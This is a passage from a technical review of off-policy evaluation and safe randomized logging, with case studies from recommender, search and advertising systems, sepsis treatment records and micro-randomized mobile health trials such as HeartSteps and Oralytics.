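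Sometimes the actions that need the most data are the unsafe ones. Mukherjee and colleagues construct a case with a single situation and three actions. The production action has a safety score of 0.5, the second action 0.5 + α and the third 0. The first two have a reward variance of 0.001 and the third 0.25. If the target policy takes all three equally often, the most accurate design takes the third action 89% of the time. With α = 0.1, the safety limit allows it at most 25% of the time, and the variance of the estimate is at least 3.3 times as high as under the unconstrained design, however long the log is. They call such cases intractable, although the estimate still improves with more data.

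For cases that are tractable in this sense, the paper compares SaVeR with a design that has the same budget but knows all the variances in advance. With n decisions, SaVeR's extra mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 decisions divides this extra error by about 1,000 and the rest of the error by only 100. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that only one path leads to each situation, which is rarely true of a real controller.

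In single-decision simulations with 11 and 30 actions, SaVeR became more accurate than Wan and colleagues' design as the log grew. In those simulations and in two sequential tasks, a tree of 15 situations and a 4 × 4 grid, SaVeR was also more accurate than alternating between the target and production policies under the same budget. The other methods ran the production policy more often than the limit required.

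### When the simulator is wrong

Engineers may prefer to search for a logging policy in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, but a policy that gives accurate estimates there may give poor ones on the real system. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two nested searches. The inner search changes the simulator's transition probabilities, within a range the engineers choose, to maximize the variance of the estimates. The outer search adjusts the logging policy to reduce that worst-case variance.

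They tested the method on randomly generated problems and on a simulated shop ordering stock. Their method's variance rose least when each method faced the transitions that were worst for it. Hanna and colleagues' original search did worse on this measure than running the target policy, so a logging policy designed with only one simulator can be more fragile than the target policy itself.

The paper proves that the search approaches the best worst-case variance for a simple class of policies, but the error bound contains C^(2T), where C is the largest possible weight at one step and T is the number of steps. With C = 2 and T = 20, C^(2T) is about a trillion. The method also has no safety limit, so engineers would have to add one before using the policy on real equipment.

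### Randomizing only a few steps

A simpler option is to randomize at a few chosen steps and follow the production policy at the rest. At each of those remaining steps, any target policy that agrees with the production policy has the same action probabilities as the logging policy, so the step has a weight of 1.

Suppose the production policy is deterministic and makes 100 decisions a day. Engineers want to know what would happen if the controller reduced power once, at the 40th decision, and otherwise behaved as it does now. The table compares randomizing every decision with tossing a coin only at the 40th.

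| | 2% chance of reduced power at every step | Coin toss at step 40 only |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions per day, on average | 2 | 0.5 |
| Days in 1,000 that match the target | 2.7 | 500 |
| Weight of a matching day | 369 | 2 |

The coin toss gives far more useful data with a quarter as many reductions. Because the return covers the whole day, the estimate includes delayed effects, such as the extra electricity needed to cool the room again. Per-decision weighting or a good value model would narrow the gap, but per-decision weighting still uses long products for late rewards, and a value model adds the assumptions described above.

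Engineers can then use the log to evaluate any policy that differs from the production policy only at the chosen steps. Three coin tosses a day give eight possible combinations, each with a weight of 8, and ten tosses give 1,024 combinations. A policy that reduces power at any other step has no overlap with the log. It therefore makes sense to randomize the steps where candidate policies are most likely to differ. Engineers can define these steps by the situation instead of the clock, for example as the first time each day that the outdoor temperature passes 30°C.

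A cooling system's trajectory has no natural end, so engineers also have to leave enough time between random choices for the effect of one to fade before the next. Otherwise, each measured effect includes some of the previous one. If an effect takes two hours to fade, they get at most 12 separate trials a day, although the controller makes 288 decisions. If a coin toss decides whether each trial reduces power, collecting 200 trials of reduced power would take a little over a month.

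### Safe once, unsafe when repeated

Suppose the room is at 22°C and the equipment is at risk above 27°C. Each five minutes of reduced power warms the room by one degree, and each five minutes of full power cools it by one degree until it is back at 22°C. One reduction is harmless, but six in a row take the room to 28°C. A log that contains only isolated reductions does not show this, so a model fitted to it might predict that six reductions in a row save six times as much electricity as one, without any risk.

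Independent randomization at every step can also cause such a run by chance. A controller that decides every five minutes and reduces power 10% of the time would do so six times in a row about once in ten years. If it reduced power half the time, this would happen about twice a day. A limit on each action's immediate effect wouldn't prevent these runs, because each reduction is within the limit.

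Engineers can forbid reduced power when the room is above 25°C, or for half an hour after the last random reduction. Whenever the ban applies, they have to record a propensity of zero for reduced power. They also need to measure whatever builds up. If heat accumulates in a coolant tank without a sensor, for example, the room may look normal until the tank can't absorb any more.

With such a ban, the log can't show how a policy of repeated reductions would perform. Engineers who need to know can treat a short planned sequence as one action. For example, the controller could toss one coin to choose between three reductions in a row and three periods at full power. The weight is then 2 instead of the 8 that three separate tosses would give, and engineers can check the highest temperature the sequence should reach before they allow it.

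## Practice in recommender, search and advertising systems

Randomizing usually does less harm on a website than in a datacenter or a hospital. A bad recommendation tends to lose a click, and a large site makes millions of decisions a day, so randomizing even a small share of them produces a usable log. Published designs differ mainly in how much of the page they randomize, and few of the companies behind them have reported how much they lost by doing so.

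### A slice of fully random traffic

The simplest design is to choose uniformly at random on a subset of visits. Yahoo did this in November 2009 for the main story on its front page. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles, and the site picked from it at random for one group of visitors. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* used ten days of this log, with about 40 million events. Each article had a propensity of about 1/20, so any policy that picks from the pool has overlap, and a deterministic candidate policy still matches the logged choice in about 2 million events. The paper doesn't give the random group's share of Yahoo's traffic and reports click rates only relative to an undisclosed constant, so outsiders can't calculate how many clicks the random choices lost.

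ZOZO has published enough data from its fashion site, ZOZOTOWN, to calculate how many clicks it lost by randomizing. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes seven days in late November 2019 when the site recommended three items at a time. For each impression, the site chose at random between a uniformly random policy and a bandit algorithm. In the largest campaign, which had 80 items, the random policy handled about 10% of impressions. Users clicked on 0.35% of its recommendations and 0.50% of the bandit's. The random policy therefore drew 30% fewer clicks per recommendation, and the campaign as a whole lost about 3% of the clicks it would have received with the bandit alone, which is above the 2% limit in the earlier examples.

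The random slice contains about 1.4 million rows, or roughly 17,000 per item. At a click rate of 0.35%, each item gets only about 60 clicks, so the standard error of its click rate is about 13% of the rate. The log is too small to evaluate whole lists, because there are 492,960 ordered lists of three items from 80 and the log has at most a few rows for each. Saito and colleagues assume that a click depends only on the item and its position, which lets them evaluate one position at a time.

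*Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) points out that the log gives an item's click probability in a slot, for that week's audience and alongside that week's other items, but not the value of a policy for the whole list. The items' relative appeal also changed during the week, and the log can't show whether the items themselves, the audience or the neighbouring items caused the change. An estimate based on the weekly average could be wrong for a policy that adapts from day to day.

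### Production policies that already choose at random

ZOZO's bandit algorithm was itself random because it used *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one value from each range, and shows the items with the highest draws. Every item has some chance of being shown, but there is no simple formula for the propensities, so ZOZO saved the algorithm's settings and estimated the propensities by simulating the draws many times. These estimates are least reliable for the smallest propensities, which matter most. With 10,000 simulated draws, an item with a true propensity of one in 100,000 would usually get an estimate of zero.

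YouTube introduced randomness by sampling from a shortlist of videos that were given the highest probabilities by one of the models that propose videos. The system can also always include the few top videos and sample only the rest. YouTube's engineers ruled out picking videos uniformly at random, even occasionally, because that would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. In a live test, sampling from the shortlist made no statistically significant difference to how long people watched.

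The engineers then tested whether the random data improved the model. They gave 5% of users random recommendations from a model trained partly on that group's data, and compared them with another 5% whose recommendations came from a deterministic system. The first group watched 0.07% more. The gain was tiny, but it came from a small amount of random data, and randomizing appears not to have reduced viewing in this case.

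The log is of limited use for off-policy evaluation because videos outside the shortlist have a propensity of zero. If the system always includes the top videos, the log also has no data on what would happen without them. A separate ranking model then selects which of the proposed videos users see, so the first model's sampling probability isn't the probability that a video appears on the screen.

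### Random insertions in a feed

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the video app Kuaishou randomized single places in an otherwise normal feed. The company picked a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing spam such as advertisements, and more than 200,000 users, who didn't know about the experiment. Whenever the recommender produced a list for one of these users, the app, with a fixed probability, replaced a random video in the list with one drawn uniformly from the pool.

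The random insertions ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022. The published data cover 1,186,059 insertions for 27,285 users, or about 2.6 per user per day. Gao and colleagues dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which removed more than 85% of the original users and probably left the most active ones.

Kuaishou kept the insertion probability secret for commercial reasons, but analysts still know the propensity given that an insertion happened, because every pool video was equally likely to fill an inserted place. Sparse data are a bigger problem, since a deterministic rule for filling those places would match only one insertion in 7,583, or about 156 rows. The log is better suited to estimating averages over many videos, such as how people respond to a category. It also provides little evidence about the full catalogue, because these users' ordinary feeds contained 32 million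 different videos over a month.

In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the random insertions to audit Kuaishou's ordinary logs. Companies often rank categories of content by average engagement and use the ranking to decide what to buy or promote. But the recommender determines who sees each video, so a category can rank well because its videos were shown to people who were likely to watch them. For each of 38 categories, the audit compares the average share of a video that people watched in the ordinary logs with the average share they watched in the random insertions.

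To make the logs comparable, Zhang and colleagues kept only users and videos that appear in both logs, and only users whose ordinary feed covered at least five categories. They repeated these filters until there was nothing more to remove. That left 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, with 467,919 rows in the random log and 180,645 in the ordinary log.

People watched 34% of a video on average when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was inserted at random. This gives a rough idea of how much an insertion reduces engagement, which Kuaishou hasn't published. The category averages in the ordinary log differed from those in the random log by 0.19 on average, mostly because people watched more of the recommended videos overall. With that overall shift removed, the average error was 0.05. Seven of the top ten categories were the same in both logs.

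Subtracting each user's average and then taking the overall level from the random data cut the total error by 80%, but it cut the error in the differences between categories by only 21% and hardly changed the ranking. Correcting each category by its own gap worked better. Zhang and colleagues calculated the gaps from the insertions of 22 to 30 April and used them to correct the ordinary averages of 1 to 8 May. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 for a single correction to all categories. A short period of random insertions can therefore improve later reports, at least for a week. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues could not show that subtracting user averages led to better choices of the top categories.

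Overlap failed in several places:

- Only 51% of the users in the ordinary log met the conditions, so the results may not apply to people with narrower feeds.
- For the users who remained, 1,788 videos appeared only as random insertions. They made up most of the quarter of random rows that had no counterpart in the ordinary log.
- The data don't include a video's position in the list or the video it replaced. Part of the gap between 34% and 13% could come from position, and nobody can check.
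- Of the users eligible at the start of the test on later data, only 61% appeared in both logs in the final week.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a recommender that rarely showed some combinations of user and video. With overlap this weak, even exactly known propensities helped little. The effective sample size was 5.3% of the rows overall and about nine observations in the worst category. Weighting estimated the differences between categories with an average error of 0.052, compared with 0.021 for subtracting user averages. With five times as many views per user, the weighting error fell to 0.026.

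### Swapping search results

People click on high-ranked search results partly because of their position. In a search engine for academic articles, users clicked on the fifth result in about 5% of searches. They clicked on the fiftieth result more often than that when the engine moved it to first or second place. If the ranking is fixed, the log therefore can't be used to separate the effect of a result's quality on clicks from the effect of its position.

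Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, separate the effects of relevance and position on clicks by randomly swapping neighbouring results. A coin toss decides whether their method pairs results 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or leaves the first result alone and pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The method then swaps the results in each pair with 50% probability. No result moves more than one place, and on average at least half stay where they were.

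Suppose users click on A 12% of the time when it is just below B, and on B 8% of the time when it is just below A. A and B appeared in the lower position equally often, so position can't explain the difference, and A is probably more relevant. This works because the swap changes the order of two neighbours and almost nothing else on the page.

Because this randomization changes rankings so little, its logs have few other uses. For a list of exactly ten results, the method can produce 47 orderings out of 3.6 million, so IPW on whole rankings could evaluate only policies that choose among those 47. Radlinski and Joachims prove that a learning algorithm could find the ideal ranking with enough data on every pair, but the method never compares results that are far apart in the original list. They suggest occasionally inserting random documents to provide the missing comparisons, which would disrupt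 the rankings more.

They tested the method on about 44,000 searches over three months. Because they had no relevance ratings for these searches, they moved the fiftieth result into one of the top eight places, assuming it was usually worse. The clicks were consistent with this assumption, and the difference was statistically significant for the first five pairs.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use larger swaps to measure the effect of position itself. They assume that the click rate of a result at rank k is

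click rate = p_k × (chance of a click if the user looks at the result)

where p_k is the chance that a user looks at rank k. Swapping the top result with the one at rank k leaves the second factor unchanged, so the ratio of that result's click rates in the two places is p_k/p_1. If results got clicks 30% of the time at the top and 6% of the time at rank 5, the ratio would be 0.2, and each later click at rank 5 would count five times as much as one at the top.

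Joachims and colleagues ran a live test on another search engine for scientific articles, which swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. This is more intrusive than swapping neighbours, since the best result may end up on the second page, but it lasted only seven days. They then trained a new ranking on 21 days of clicks logged without randomization, weighted by the estimated ratios. To compare it with each of two other rankings, they mixed the results of both and counted which ones users preferred. The new ranking won 87 comparisons against the hand-tuned production ranking and lost 48. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 and lost 60.

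With these ratios, engineers can estimate how high a new ranking would place the results users found relevant, without running the ranking. The method can't detect relevant results so far down that nobody looks at them. It also assumes that the chance of a user looking at a result depends only on its rank. Radlinski and Joachims found that people were slightly less likely to click on a result if the one above it was poor, so this assumption isn't quite true.

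Even these swaps may be unnecessary. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) estimates the effect of position from the logs of several past rankings, which put the same result in different places. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) does so for eBay without changing any live results. A company that does use swaps needn't make them half of the time, since *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes the same calculation for any fixed swap probability.

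### Noise in an auction's settings

Bing applied random multipliers to its reserves, the minimum scores for prominent ads. This randomness affected users less directly, and on many pages it made no visible difference.

Engineers can use the log to evaluate only a limited range of other reserve levels, and the spread of the random noise determines how wide that range is. By the usual formula, the 22 million logged pages give an effective sample size of about 14 million for a policy with reserves 18% lower and the same random spread, but only about 106,000 for reserves half as high.

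Bottou and colleagues extended the range by weighting what the user saw instead of the multiplier. Users never see the reserves, so multipliers that produce the same set of ads must produce the same clicks. If a set of ads had a 22% chance of appearing under the logging policy and has a 34% chance under the target, its weight is 34/22, whichever multiplier produced it. A page with no eligible ads gets a weight of 1, because no reserve could have changed it. For revenue, the weights must also account for the price of each click, which depends on the scores.

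The engineers also check whether an estimate is uncertain because the noise is too narrow or because the log has too few pages. They set very large weights to zero and then average the weights over all rows. If the average is 0.95, about 5% of the target policy's pages lie where the log has hardly any data. With rewards between 0 and 1, those pages could add anything from 0 to 0.05 to the estimate. Logging for longer with the same noise does little to reduce this uncertainty, so the engineers would have to widen the noise. If the average is close to 1 and the estimate is still imprecise, they need to log more pages.

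| Design | Policies it can evaluate | Policies it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random slice | Any rule for picking one item from the pool | Rules that use new items, or whole lists in which items affect each other |
| Random production policy | Those that favour much the same items | Those that depend on items it rarely or never shows |
| Random insertions | Those that place single pool videos in a normal feed, if they spread their choices widely | Those that change much of the feed |
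| Swaps of neighbours | Those that reverse a few adjacent results | Most other rankings |
| Swaps with the top result | Rankings of results that users already see, if looking depends only on rank | Those that depend on results nobody sees |
| Noise in reserves | Nearby reserve levels, including different ones for each query | Distant levels, or new rules for the auction |

### From the logged choice to the screen

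On a large platform, several systems may change the controller's choice before a user sees it. These include auctions and business rules, and Malmir and colleagues also list caching and audience targeting at Meta. The log doesn't record most of these changes.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the controller picks an alternative with probability 0.02. The alternative succeeds 60% of the time and the default 70%. Suppose a later filter replaces half of the alternatives with the default. If the log records what finally appeared but keeps the propensity of 0.02, it contains about 100 rows with the alternative, each with a weight of 50. IPW then gives about 0.3 instead of 0.6, because the true propensity was 0.01. If the log records the controller's choice instead, about 100 of the 200 rows contain rewards from the default, and the estimate is about 0.65.

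A quick test for the first mistake is to average the importance weights. The average should be about 1 with correct propensities and full overlap, but here it is 0.5. This test does not detect the second mistake, so engineers also have to compare the chosen action with the one that appeared. It is better to run the filter before the random choice, so that nothing changes the choice later. If the filter removes four of ten ads and the controller picks uniformly at random from the other six, each of those six has a propensity of 1/6.

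Some companies can't record propensities. At YouTube, many systems supplied recommendations, some of them deterministic and outside the team's control, so the engineers trained a model to estimate how often the combined systems would show each video. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also uses an approximate logging policy, and it multiplies the resulting ratios over several steps of a session, which compounds errors in the estimated probabilities. If each estimate is 10% too low, a weight over five steps is about 70% too high.

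Caching can leave a log with fewer random choices than rows. If the system shows each cached page ten times, 10,000 rows contain only 1,000 random choices. An analyst who treats the rows as independent could report a standard error up to three times too small. The log should include an identifier for each random draw so that analysts can group the rows that share one.

Engineers need to log the features as carefully as the action, saving them exactly as the controller received them and recording which were missing. At Yahoo, the live system sometimes timed out while fetching a user's features, and its models updated late. An offline evaluation with complete features describes a policy that never has these problems. Recomputing the features afterwards can be worse, because a user's click history may then include the click used to score the policy.

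Rewards may also arrive late. YouTube added up activity over 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. Suppose a shop closes its log after a day, but half of the people who buy a coat take three days to decide. The log then records half the true reward for coats but the full reward for shirts, which people buy at once. Using the same waiting period for every row, long enough to include most purchases, prevents this but delays the evaluation.

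Waiting doesn't help when a recommendation shown to one user affects another. Douglas and colleagues warn that feeds with several slots and social platforms with network effects may violate the basic assumption that a reward depends only on the action in that situation. Advertising has the same difficulty because budgets are limited. If an advertiser can pay for 100 clicks a day and random placements use 20 of them, the ad disappears sooner from everyone else's pages. Bottou and colleagues assigned individual page views, rather than users, to the experiment, and state that their estimates leave out how users and advertisers would react to a permanent change. Advertisers might well bid differently if reserve prices rose permanently, and page-level randomization can't measure that response.

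### Offline estimates compared with live results

Yahoo made the most detailed of these comparisons. It used a policy that always showed the article with the highest estimated click rate for a separate group of visitors, and evaluated the same policy by replaying the random log from the same ten days. The offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for the policy on each day.

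They matched only after the researchers counted consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one. Visitors in the live group often saw the same article several times, and people probably become less likely to click on an article each time they see it. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different article each time.

A harder test used three learning algorithms, each run live on about two million views a day. Unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article into the main spot, so the live and offline rates no longer agreed. The researchers instead checked whether the offline rate was off by the same proportion for different algorithms. They fitted a line to the daily proportions for two algorithms at a time, where a slope of 1 would be ideal. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for a simple algorithm and a personalized one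 over 18 days in 2010. They concluded that offline evaluation compares algorithms reliably. That seems right for large differences, but if the line passes near the origin, a slope of 1.113 could mean an error of around 10% in the comparison, enough to reverse the order of two similar policies.

The close match at Bing involved only a small change to one number. Choosing among Meta's five very similar candidates without propensities was much harder.

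These results fit how companies described their practice in 2026. According to Malmir and colleagues, Meta can run only a few live tests, so it uses offline estimates to remove bad candidates and decide which of the others to test first. Douglas and colleagues, one of whom works at Spotify, describe the same sequence for content platforms. The offline estimates have to be accurate enough that the best candidates reach the A/B test, which is then used to choose which of them to launch.

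## Practice in medicine

Medical researchers also want to use old records to decide which policies to test. But the doctors in those records didn't choose treatments at random, and nobody logged how likely they were to choose each one. When researchers have randomized repeated decisions, they have mostly begun with actions that do little harm, such as phone messages.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

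In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a dosing policy on intensive care records. They estimated that its value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched the policy's recommendations.

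Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain why such estimates are hard to trust. Three of them, including Komorowski, also worked on the dosing policy above. The group trained a similar policy on the records of 19,275 patients. Every four hours it chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each. The average stay has 13 of these decisions, and the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the patient survived.

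The policy is deterministic, so with trajectory weights a patient counts only if the doctors made the recommended choice every time. The effective sample size can't be larger than the number of such patients. Gottesman and colleagues kept a fifth of the patients, about 3,855, for evaluation. If doctors agreed with the policy at 80% of decisions, independently each time, about 212 of those patients would match it throughout. At 70% agreement the number falls to 37, and at 50% there would probably be none.

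Gottesman and colleagues got unstable estimates of a learned policy's value. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by 5% for each step before the outcome. On this scale the doctors' policy, under which 21% of patients died, is worth about 30. Across 50 random splits of the data, estimators that didn't self-normalize the weights gave values that varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. A fitted model gave steady estimates of about 70, but even if every patient survived, the value would be only about 50 unless stays also became much shorter. A self-normalized doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. That advantage disappeared with a self-normalized estimator that used no model, so it may have come from the model's overestimates.

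Comparing mortality between patients who did and didn't receive the recommended doses avoids these huge weights, but it can be misleading. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, and 5% of them die with or without vasopressors. The other 200 are severely ill, and 50% of them die with vasopressors and 70% without. Doctors give vasopressors to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. Under a policy of never giving vasopressors, 740 patients received the recommended treatment, and 7% of them die, compared with 36% of the others. The policy looks good because most of those 740 patients were only mildly ill. If doctors adopted it, deaths would rise from 144 to 180.

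Statisticians call severity a *confounder* here because it influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the records contain severity, analysts can estimate the propensities separately for mild and severe cases and weight accordingly. They can't do this if the choice also depended on a factor that nobody recorded, such as how a patient looked to the nurse. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can show that the records contain every such factor, so researchers have to rely on doctors' judgement.

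The learned policies had alarming features. One tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment and many died anyway, so the algorithm favoured an approach doctors had rarely or never tried. The policies also depended heavily on how the researchers summarized each patient. When the researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups again from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

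Better estimators have not fully solved these problems, and Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still describe evaluation as a severe challenge. Researchers can use hospital records to find policies worth testing, but the records are weak evidence that a policy is safe to use.

### Randomizing every prompt

Phone apps that encourage healthy habits can produce much better logs. In a *micro-randomized trial*, the app randomizes whether to send a prompt at each opportunity, so each participant provides dozens or hundreds of small experiments.

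HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks based on things like the user's location and calendar. It can send a suggestion at five points in the day, such as the morning commute or after dinner. In its first trial, 44 adults used it for six weeks, and the app randomized suggestions with fixed probabilities. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, although chance could explain a difference of that size. The effect was much larger at the start and faded as people got used to the messages.

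With fixed probabilities, the app keeps sending prompts to people who ignore them. A bandit algorithm can learn when prompts work, but it may nearly stop trying one of the options. Designers therefore let the algorithm choose the probability of sending a prompt, but only between a minimum and a maximum.

### Setting the floor from statistical power

*Power Constrained Bandits* by Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020) derives these limits from the trial's *statistical power*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the effect is constant. Suppose a trial has M decisions in total and the app sends a prompt with probability π each time. About πM decisions then have a prompt and (1 − π)M don't. If σ² is the variance of the outcomes around their average, the difference between the two groups' averages has a variance of

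σ²/(πM) + σ²/((1 − π)M) = σ² / (π(1 − π)M)

To detect an effect of size δ, the trial needs δ² divided by this variance to be at least some number c. For 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, c is about 7.85. Rearranging gives

π(1 − π) ≥ Δ, where Δ = cσ² / (Mδ²)

The left side is at most 0.25, when the app tosses a fair coin, and it shrinks as π approaches 0 or 1. Setting it equal to Δ and solving the quadratic equation gives the limits:

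π_min = (1 − √(1 − 4Δ))/2 and π_max = (1 + √(1 − 4Δ))/2

A trial with 70 participants and one decision a day for each over 70 days has 4,900 decisions. If the effect is a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, Δ is about 0.16 and the limits are about 0.2 and 0.8.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Decisions | Δ | Permitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,900 | 0.16 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
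| 0.1 | 9,800 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 4,900 | 0.64 | None |
| 0.05 | 19,600 | 0.16 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

In the third row, even a fair coin wouldn't give enough power, so the researchers would have to recruit more people or run the trial for longer.

Yao and colleagues allow the effect to vary, so they replace Mδ² with the expected sum of the squared effects over all participants and decisions. If prompts work for only half of the trial, this sum is half as large and Δ doubles. They prove that in large trials the power is at least the desired level, whatever probabilities the algorithm picks within the limits. The guarantee depends on what the researchers assume about the noise and the effect before the trial. If they overestimate the effect of prompts, they will set the floor too low.

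The limits reduced participants' steps only modestly in simulations based on HeartSteps, with 20 people and one decision a day for 90 days. The bandit algorithms reached 80% power only with the limits, though they earned more reward without them. For one algorithm, the limits reduced each person's steps by about 100 a day, which is 1% to 2% for someone who walks 5,000 to 10,000. Randomizing with a fair coin gave the most power but the fewest steps. Wrong assumptions about the noise had fairly little effect on power, but leaving out one important feature of the treatment effect reduced power to about 40% for one algorithm.

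The limits can also interfere with the algorithm's learning, because it learns from some actions it would not have selected. Yao and colleagues suggest leaving those decisions out of the data the algorithm learns from while keeping them in the researchers' log. In the simulations, this worked about as well as restricting the probabilities.

A floor of 0.2 also keeps the importance weight for any single decision at 5 or below, but the weights multiply over a long trial, so they are of little use for evaluating a policy of always sending a prompt. The main analysis of a micro-randomized trial therefore usually estimates only the effect of one prompt when the earlier decisions follow the trial's policy.

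### Brushing reminders in Oralytics

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient had an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the patient's usual brushing time, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven patients, which left 72 patients and about 10,000 decisions.

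The algorithm used the time of day, how well the patient had brushed in the past week, how many prompts they had received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Its reward was the quality of the brushing, minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. Every Sunday it updated its estimates with data from all patients.

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that changing the algorithm during a preregistered trial would jeopardize the trial's validity. The researchers therefore had to put safeguards in place from the beginning. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) lists several. The algorithm kept its probabilities within a fixed range away from 0 and 1 and saved each one. Staff checked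 every day whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts. The software immediately sent an email about any fault that could harm patients, damage the data or stop the algorithm from learning.

The system also had planned responses to faults:

- Each morning it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch a new schedule, it followed the last one it had.
- If the system couldn't build a schedule from the patient's data, it chose each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
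- If some data were missing or malformed, it stored them but didn't learn from them.

The trial used all three. The algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 patients the first time and 24 the second. Their phones continued with older schedules. These responses protect the log as well as the patients, since every prompt still has a known probability if the researchers record which schedule the phone was using. A different fault did more damage to the data. Another part of the system stopped waiting for the algorithm too early and sent some patients blank schedules, so their true probability of a prompt was zero, regardless of the probability the algorithm had assigned. Staff noticed that few patients had prompts scheduled, engineers fixed the fault the next business day, and the team recorded which decisions it had affected.

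The algorithm seems to have learned when prompts help. They appeared to work in the evening for patients who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, but not in the morning for patients who already brushed well and had opened it. To check whether such patterns were luck, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in the situation being tested. These two patterns stood out from the simulations, but a third that had looked promising did not. The team examined 16 situations, so one or two might look convincing by chance.

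This evidence concerns the algorithm, not dental health, which the researchers left to a separate analysis. They planned a second trial for spring 2025 that would randomly assign patients to ordinary care with or without the app and compare their dental health at the end.

### When the algorithm learns from everyone at once

Oralytics combined data from all patients because 140 noisy decisions are too few to learn much about one person. Pooling makes the patients' data depend on one another. If prompts work well by chance for the first few patients, the algorithm sends more of them to everyone else. Weighting by the recorded propensities still prevents bias in the estimate, but the usual formulas for its standard error are valid only if each patient's data are independent.

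Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, prove that these formulas can underestimate the standard error, which makes an effect look more certain than it is. Their corrected formula includes the extra variation from the algorithm's learning. It is valid even if the algorithm's model of patients is wrong, as long as the algorithm would settle on much the same policy each time a large enough trial was repeated.

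With common algorithms, repeating a trial with new people from the same population may not give the same result. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) describes some simple settings in which the estimated treatment effect would be clearly positive in some repetitions and clearly negative in others. Adding more participants would not make either result less frequent.

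Suppose prompts make no difference in the first week, but later annoy people who get a lot of them and help people who get few. After the first week, an algorithm that always favours the apparently better action sends prompts with probability 0.8 if they looked slightly helpful and 0.2 if they looked slightly harmful. Because the prompts had no real effect that week, chance determines which probability it uses. In half of the trials, people get many prompts and the later effect is negative. In the other half, they get few and the effect is positive. Adding participants doesn't help, because the estimated first-week effect in a larger trial will still be slightly above or below zero.

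The remedy is to let the probability of sending a prompt change gradually with the estimated benefit, as Oralytics did with a smooth curve. If prompts appear almost useless, the probability is then close to 0.5 in every repetition, whether chance made the estimate slightly positive or slightly negative. The algorithm gives up some reward when one action is only slightly better, but the loss is small because the two actions yield similar rewards.

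Another answer is to run a separate algorithm for each person, as Yao and colleagues do, which keeps people's data independent. The Oralytics researchers tested this in a simulation built from their trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared learning and 69.4 with separate learning, and there was no clear difference for the patients who brushed worst. A team that wanted a simple analysis could reasonably accept the loss of 0.3 seconds.

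### Hold-out sets for risk scores

Hospitals also use many models that estimate a patient's risk, which doctors consider when choosing a treatment. These *risk scores* become less accurate as populations and care change, so hospitals have to refit them. Refitting is harder if the score is useful.

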